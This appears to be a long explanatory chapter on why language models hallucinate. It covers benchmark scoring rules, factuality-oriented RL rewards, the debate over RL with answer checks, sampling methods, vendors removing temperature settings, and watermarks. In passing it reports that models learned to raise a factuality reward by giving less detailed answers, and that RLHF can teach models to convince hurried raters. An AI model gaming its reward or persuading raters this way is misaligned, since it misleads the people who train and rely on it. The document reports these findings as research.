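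The connection with judging also covers errors that don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as a few tokens instead of as letters, which makes counting hard, although another DeepSeek model got it right by spelling the word out first. Kalai and colleagues also describe an old type of model that sees only the previous two words. Those words don't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so the model must be wrong at least half the time when "She lost it" and "He lost it" are equally common openings.

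The theorem covers any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, not just predicting one word at a time, and Kalai and colleagues note that people also produce one word at a time. Training makes δ small because a miscalibrated model is easy to improve. For example, if the accepted statements have too little probability in total, raising all their probabilities by the same factor lowers the loss.

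### Scoring that rewards guesses

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

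Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, which could include an honest "I don't know".

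A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model with a probability c of being right expects

c − (1 − c) × L

Guessing is worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t if the penalty for a wrong answer is t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 version mistakenly gives 2). A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it guesses, so it does better by not answering.

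| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its earlier refusals to answer were not due to having less knowledge than o4-mini.

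Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, in mainstream benchmarks and not only in special tests of hallucination. A model could then guess when errors are harmless and hold back when they are serious.

They tested how this affects the incentive to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. With ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, although it also made fewer errors. With the rule stated in the prompt, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the safeguard had the model choose the better of its two answers instead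 of declining.

However, stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that follows stated rules may still guess too much in ordinary use. Penalties for wrong answers also work only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After training on ratings from people who believe that Sydney is the capital, the imagined model gives "Sydney" a probability of 89%. If it treated that as its confidence, it would answer "Sydney" at a threshold of 75% and be penalized.

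Kalai and colleagues argue that better search doesn't solve the problem, because a model still has to decide what to write when a search finds nothing conclusive, and the usual scoring still rewards a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that some questions are impossible for any model to answer, however large.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that accuracy scoring causes hallucination. The experiments show that accuracy scores make a safeguard look bad, but nobody has trained the same model under both kinds of scoring across the industry's benchmarks to measure the effect on hallucination.

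### Guess rates in late 2026

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalize errors (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

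The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 59% means that, of the remaining questions, the model answered 59% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are false.

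Artificial Analysis reported the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models in a late October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, adds a second setting for Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
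|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

A low rate does not mean a high level of knowledge, since a program that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. On the benchmark's previous version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B.

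A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean many false statements. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best accuracy on the leaderboard, 79%, and the best overall score, 67. The difference implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. A model that knew only 20% of the answers and guessed wrong on a fifth of the rest would have a rate of just 20%, but it would get 16% of all questions wrong. A user who wants to know how often a model will mislead them needs both its accuracy and its rate.

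OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 59%. This weakens the idea that leaderboards force models to guess. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to choose how cautious a model should be.

At least one prominent leaderboard has also changed its incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in the firm's overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If a model knows 60 of 100 answers and leaves the rest blank, adding one guess raises its expected score only if the guess has at least a 56% chance of being right. If it knows 80, the guess needs a 71% chance, because one error counts for more among 20 remaining questions than among 40. This part of the index rewards models for leaving doubtful answers blank, though other parts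 still score answers as right or wrong.

### Turning a checker's verdicts into rewards

A scoring rule can also serve as the reward in training. The model writes answers, a checker compares them with sources, and developers adjust the weights to make answers that score well more likely. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this training checks answers against evidence.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this with pairs of answers in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had Llama 2 models write several answers to each prompt and used a program based on FActScore to estimate the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. They then used DPO to train the models to favor the answer with the higher share. The trained seven-billion-parameter model's share of false claims was 58% lower than that of Meta's chat version in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. The prose also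 became plainer and less conversational.

Another version of the training ranked answers by the model's own confidence in each claim instead of by agreement with Wikipedia. This also reduced errors, but the reward is based on the model's own judgment, so this training would strengthen any misconception the model holds consistently.

Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are supported can favor short answers over detailed ones. An answer with two claims, both correct, scores higher (100%) than one with 18 correct claims out of 20 (90%). Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) that models learned to raise this score during reinforcement learning by giving less detailed or less relevant answers. They therefore also rewarded the amount of correct detail and the answer's relevance to the question. Across six benchmarks, the hallucination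 rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the level of detail rose by 23%, with no loss of overall helpfulness.

For short questions, the main problem is deciding when to decline. *TruthRL* (Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The training program samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and two refusals. If only correct answers earned a point, all eight would score zero and the model would learn nothing. Under TruthRL's rule, the average is −0.75, so the refusals score above it and become more likely. Compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, TruthRL reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and raised a combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1%. The drawback is more refusals,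 and too heavy a penalty for wrong answers would lead a model to decline questions it could have answered correctly.

Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule for long answers in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a checker with access to retrieved documents finds no factual errors in the answer, and 0 if it finds any, whether one or ten. In tests on Qwen3 models, this reward reduced hallucinations in long answers by 39.3%. The models also learned to answer "I don't know" to some short questions, and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. They did not get worse at mathematics, code or following instructions, whereas a reward that rose gradually with accuracy made answers worse in other respects.

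The ideal RLHF formula helps explain the difference. If error-free answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the error-free answers keep their old proportions relative to one another, so training doesn't push the model to swap a good, detailed answer for a slightly safer one. It still favours shorter answers somewhat, because each extra claim is another chance to make an error. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time.

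The Australian example shows how the rules for short answers differ. Suppose the model starts with a 10% chance of answering "I don't know" and divides the other 90% among the cities as before, and β is 0.5. The last row assumes that a refusal passes the check because it contains no false claim.

| Reward rule | Canberra | I don't know | Wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 10% | 59% |
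| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 1 if correct, 0 for a refusal, −1 if wrong | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 1 if free of errors, otherwise 0 | 63% | 20% | 16% |

Rewarding only correct answers makes the model more accurate but also less likely to output "I don't know". The rule in the last row doubles the refusals. The KL penalty keeps the model from refusing every question.

A model can also report how sure it is instead of choosing between an answer and silence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q with each answer, and used the reward

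reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time expects 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.24 if it states 95%. Honest confidence therefore earns the most. The training improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse.

Becker and colleagues' biographies showed that the tension between errors and usefulness continued in 2026. All-or-nothing scoring has also spread to evaluation. Artificial Analysis's current version of a benchmark for legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

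### What the weights keep from a check

After training ends, the checker's verdicts remain only as changes to the model's probabilities. The imagined model might now write "Canberra" 93% of the time, but no program checks an atlas when a user asks the question, and nothing marks the other 7% of answers as errors. A verdict stored this way can also go out of date, as "Nur-Sultan" did.

One advantage of training over a live check is that its effects can extend to questions no checker has seen. A model rewarded for declining to give obscure birthdays may also decline to give obscure dates of death. But this depends on whether the new question resembles those in training, and the model may also decline to give a date it could have given correctly.

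Errors in the checker also affect what the model learns. If the checker rejects true claims about obscure people because it can't find a source, the model learns to leave such claims out. If the checker misses certain kinds of error, training doesn't discourage them and may encourage them, much as RLHF can teach a model to convince hurried raters.

This makes it risky to use the same checker in training and afterwards. Take the checker from the earlier example, which catches 16 of 20 false claims. Suppose training removes three quarters of the errors it can catch and none of the others. Eight false claims remain, and the checker catches only four of them, or 50% instead of 80%. The model makes fewer errors, but the checker misses a larger share of them. A different checker, with other sources and another underlying model, would be more likely to find the errors that remain.

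## Reasoning models and the withdrawal of sampling settings

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often using thousands of tokens, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, made such models popular. Developers train them with rewards based on a checker's results, as in training for factuality, but the checker is far simpler. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. The reward is 1 if the answer matches or the code passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

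### Rewards from answer checks

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to each problem. As in TruthRL, it then makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. If every solution is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

A confident tone can help a wrong answer get past a reward model or a hurried rater, but not past an answer key. The key covers very little of the text, though. Suppose a solution begins "A train leaves Sydney, the capital of Australia, at 60 km/h" and ends with the correct travel time. It earns the full reward, and training makes the whole solution more likely, including the false statement. Tests of code also cover only some of what a program does. A program that looks up capital cities could return Sydney for Australia and still pass if no test included Australia. If a test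 listed Sydney as the right answer, only a program with that mistake would pass.

A correct final answer can also follow from faulty steps. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read their models' solutions to the hardest AIME problems the models had answered correctly. The AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition. One model trained with answer checks had found the right answer to six of these problems, but for two of them none of its solutions was sound.

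Each comparison with the answer key is an output check, but as with factuality rewards, the checking ends when the training does.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use the ones it has. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

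1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds only 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. To estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct, researchers calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Here is an invented example with two problems:

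| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A high pass@256 helps in practice only if the user can recognize the right answer among 256 attempts. A programmer can do this by running tests, but a person asking about history usually has no comparable check. Yue and colleagues use the measure to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

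### New ability or better odds

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

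The base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. It also gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, though this evidence comes from only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Training a model on long solutions written by a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

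The ideal RLHF formula does not predict that a solvable problem will become unsolvable. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and a β of 0.5, it would raise a correct answer's probability from 1% to about 7%. But real training rewards only the solutions the model actually writes, and a model with a 1% chance of writing the correct answer has about an 8% chance of producing it in eight attempts. If it doesn't, it learns nothing from that problem, while training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights.

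*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation of the narrowing. In two small models, the lists of numbers that represent different contexts pointed in broadly similar directions, so rewarding a token in one context also raises its logit in others. Because the model samples the rewarded tokens itself, they tend to be ones it already favoured, and its confidence grows. Tomihari divides each update into two parts, and the proof covers only one of them.

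Several groups have disputed the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. ProRL argues that much longer training does extend the range of problems a model can solve, and QuestA adds partial solutions to hard training questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems by difficulty also extends that range. Partial solutions and curricula both address the shortage of successes by giving the model easier problems, which it can sometimes solve and learn from. Yue and colleagues had limited their claim to current methods and called for better ones, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

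They also differ over what counts as new. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could in principle write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct one, and base their argument on practical numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct choices in a row and the base model makes each with a probability of 50%. It would succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raised each probability to 95%, it would succeed 36% of the time. Such training would only make a solution the base model could already write more likely, but for practical purposes the model would have gained an ability.

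### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual choices that account for the difference between a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a copy trained with answer checks. The training had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The researchers then had both models score every next token. Where the two models' most probable tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it drew a token from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.4%.

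| How the text was written | Accuracy | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top token wherever the two models disagreed | 18.4% | 91% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

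The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing only the first word recovered a third of the gain. It also wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking a step, while the base model hardly ever did. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary wording changes. The benefit seems to depend on making the right choice at the right point, which a simple rule can't do.

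The four per cent figure understates the effect of the borrowed tokens. It comes to about 250 tokens in a typical answer, and each one changes the context for everything after it. Answers with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Lin and colleagues' count of changed tokens understated their effect in the same way.

The experiment also complicates the finding about pass@k. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the trained model's choices can be useful without losing as much variety as that model did. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't prove that training creates new solutions. They also ran two models at every step, so each attempt took more computation, and most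 of the detailed tests involved a single small model.

### Sharpening whole answers

If training mainly concentrates probability on answers a base model could already give, a suitable sampling method might achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescaling the results to sum to one. Lowering the temperature to 1/α has a different effect because temperature acts on one token at a time, though people often assume the two are equivalent.

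Suppose an answer can open with A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4). A leads to four equally likely endings, so each complete answer that opens with A has a probability of 0.15. B has only one ending. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings, while the other method squares those of the complete answers.

| Opening | Token temperature 0.5 | Squaring whole answers |
|---|---|---|
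| A | 0.6² = 0.36, or 69% | 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, or 36% |
| B | 0.4² = 0.16, or 31% | 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% |

In general, the weight of an opening is

- (the sum of its complete answers' probabilities)^α at a token temperature of 1/α
- the sum of (each complete answer's probability)^α when sharpening whole answers.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a result by Ji and colleagues that the weight for whole answers equals the low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor for the quality of what can follow. In the example, A's factor is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which reduces its weight from 0.36 to 0.09. B's factor is 1 because its ending is certain. Karan and Du argue that weighting whole answers helps reasoning because it favours a step that leads to one strong solution over a step that leads to many weak ones.

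Real answers are far too numerous to list, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1950s physics. The program writes a draft, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. If the rewritten part comes straight from the base model, the program accepts the new version with probability

the smaller of 1 and (new probability / old probability)^(α − 1)

In the example, with α at 2, the program always accepts a move from one of A's answers to B's, because 0.4 is more than 0.15. It accepts the reverse move 37.5% of the time (0.15 / 0.4). After many repetitions, it ends up with B's answer 64% of the time, as intended. In their experiments, Karan and Du set α to 4 and drew the rewrites at a low temperature, which requires a slightly longer formula. The program extended its draft by 192 tokens at a time and attempted ten rewrites at each stage. On mathematics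 problems, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared the method with a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics problems with GRPO:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low token temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
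| Training with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Using a low token temperature alone produced two thirds of the gain in mathematics that training did. Temperature has had a much smaller effect on tuned models' factual accuracy. Sharpening whole answers improved the mathematics results further. It also kept more variety than training did, so the model solved more problems when given several attempts.

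The method worked less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised their four-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME problems, the method scored 9.6%, compared with 16.7% for greedy decoding and 23.1% for the trained model. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition roughly doubled, to 13.1%. Holtzman and colleagues saw the same problem in GPT-2.

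Later work tries to choose better places to start rewriting. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, rewrites from positions where the next-token entropy is high, because those are more likely to be real decision points. It reports better results than rewriting from random positions. *Sample Where You Struggle* also focuses on uncertain positions and skips stretches where the model's confidence is high.

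Sharpening whole answers can reverse the order of two tokens, which temperature, top-k and top-p can't. In the version of the Australian example where "Sydney" often leads into a remark about the harbour, "Canberra." had a probability of about 31% and "Sydney." about 26%. Squaring these probabilities widens the lead of "Canberra." But Canberra gains only because Sydney's probability is split among many wordings. If the model had several ways of naming Canberra and only one of naming Sydney, the same method would favour the wrong answer.

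### How the settings disappeared

As researchers found new uses for sampling, companies were taking the ordinary settings away from customers. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. Google said it had optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for that setting, and that lower temperatures could cause loops or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

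Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, which returns an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The launch entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mentions only "breaking changes", but the entry for Opus 4.8 on 28 May confirms that the rule already applied to Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5 followed in June with the same rule. In July, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which accept all three settings but ignore them. Google says future models will return an error instead.

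OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for the probabilities of individual tokens when reasoning is on. Developers can switch reasoning off in some GPT-6 models, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Without token probabilities, they can't run self-checks that use them to measure a model's uncertainty, but they can still sample several answers and compare their meanings.

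Among these guides, only Google's warning about Gemini 3 gives a technical reason. Google gives none for ignoring the settings in its later models, and OpenAI's guide doesn't explain its rule. Anthropic recommends prompting instead of sampling settings, and notes that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

Research suggests some likely reasons for withdrawing sampling settings from reasoning models. Developers often train these models on answers drawn at a temperature of 1, as Yue and colleagues did, so the training tunes the models' probabilities for that temperature. Small changes in the error rate also matter more when the reasoning is long. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a ruinous error from one in 10,000 tokens to one in 1,000. The chance of writing 6,500 tokens without such an error then falls from 52% to 0.15%, unless the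 model corrects its mistakes. Lower temperatures risk trapping the model in repetitive loops. If tuning has already narrowed a model's distribution, the settings may make little difference.

A temperature of 1.0 is not best for every model. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and the trained model solved more problems in 256 attempts at that temperature than at 0.4 or 0.8. They could compare temperatures because the models had open weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the program that draws the tokens, so no company can remove the settings. Closed models also draw tokens, but the company now chooses the settings.

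### Effort, instructions and fixed formats

The main numerical control that remains is the effort level, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic offers five levels from low to max, with high as the default. OpenAI's levels are similar, and Google calls its version the thinking level. Higher effort usually costs more and takes longer. Anthropic warns that the maximum can make the model overthink simple tasks, and that lowering effort on Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer.

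Calderon and colleagues' tests showed that more reasoning can help a model recall a fact. The extra text still comes from the same weights, though, and the system doesn't compare it with a source unless it also searches. Higher reasoning effort doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher hallucination rate at high effort than at medium.

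Written instructions can replace some uses of the old settings. Google advises developers who want more predictable output to give the model explicit rules. Someone who wants variety can ask for five different answers at once. An instruction is part of the context, so it changes the logits themselves and can reverse their order. For example, a reminder that Australia built a new city to be its capital might well put Canberra ahead of Sydney. However, the model may not follow an instruction.

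A constraint on format is stricter. A developer supplies a grammar or a schema, which lists an answer's required fields and the kind of value each may hold. At every step, the program sets the probability of any token that couldn't continue a valid answer to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the imagined model gives 90% of its probability to text other than a city name, 5.1% to Sydney and 3.4% to Canberra. If the grammar allows only the four cities, Sydney rises to 51% and Canberra to 34%. Every answer is now a city, but the relative odds of the cities haven't changed.

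An example in Google's guide combines a schema with a web search. The schema requires the winner of a football match, the final score and the scorers, while the search is meant to supply the facts. An invented score in the right format would also satisfy the schema. A badly designed schema can even force a guess. If the only permitted values are four cities, the model cannot answer "I don't know", so a developer who wants missing information marked as missing has to include "unknown" among the options.

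Companies have also removed prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of the model's answer. Developers used it to skip introductions or to start an answer in a particular format. Anthropic and Google now recommend instructions or structured output instead. Prefilling could also affect accuracy. In the experiment with "Alright", that single opening word raised a base model's accuracy by about three percentage points.

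### Watermarks in the random draw

The random draw can also mark a text as machine-written. In the Australian example, the program picked a city using a random number between 0 and 1. A watermarking program instead computes each number from a secret key and the last few words. The numbers look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them and test whether the text follows them.

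In a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key gives each candidate token its own number r between 0 and 1. The program picks the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. If r is 0.4 for Sydney, 0.8 for Canberra and 0.5 for the other two cities, the values are 0.17 for Sydney, 0.52 for Canberra and almost zero for the rest, so the program writes "Canberra". After different words, the numbers would be different. Over all possible values of r, each token wins with exactly its usual probability p, so the watermark makes no city more likely.

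The r of a chosen token averages 1 / (1 + p), where p is the token's probability, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. A token with a probability of 50% therefore averages 0.67, but a token that was certain averages 0.5 and doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of text. Over 200 tokens with a probability of 50% each, the difference is about eight times the typical chance variation. Over 20 such tokens it is only 2.6 times, which is why short passages are hard to judge.

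Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) describes a related method, a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text picks among the candidates differently, but it too changes only the source of the randomness. When Google DeepMind used it on part of Gemini's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference. Anthropic says it adopted the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026.

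On 3 November, Anthropic announced that the watermark also covers three earlier models, Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for five other older models, but not for any model from Opus 4.7 onwards. Anthropic doesn't explain the exception, but part of the reason may be that low temperatures and small values of k leave fewer close choices, and greedy decoding has no random draw to replace.

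Fixed settings thus make a watermark more dependable, but none of the companies that removed the settings has given this as its reason. Google was already advising against lower temperatures nine months before the EU rule took effect, and it gave a different reason.

A detected watermark suggests that Claude processed a text at some point, perhaps only to translate or edit it. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark, but a complete rewrite will. The lack of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. So far, Anthropic offers detection only to selected organizations, including regulators and fact-checkers, and they learn only where the text may have come from.

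The watermark is also no guide to accuracy, because its strength depends on how sure the model is, whether or not it is right. Anthropic explains that factual passages carry less of the watermark, since a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* has only one correct next word, "Mathematica". But if training on mistaken ratings has raised the probability of "Sydney" to 89%, that false answer is marked as faintly as a true one with the same probability.
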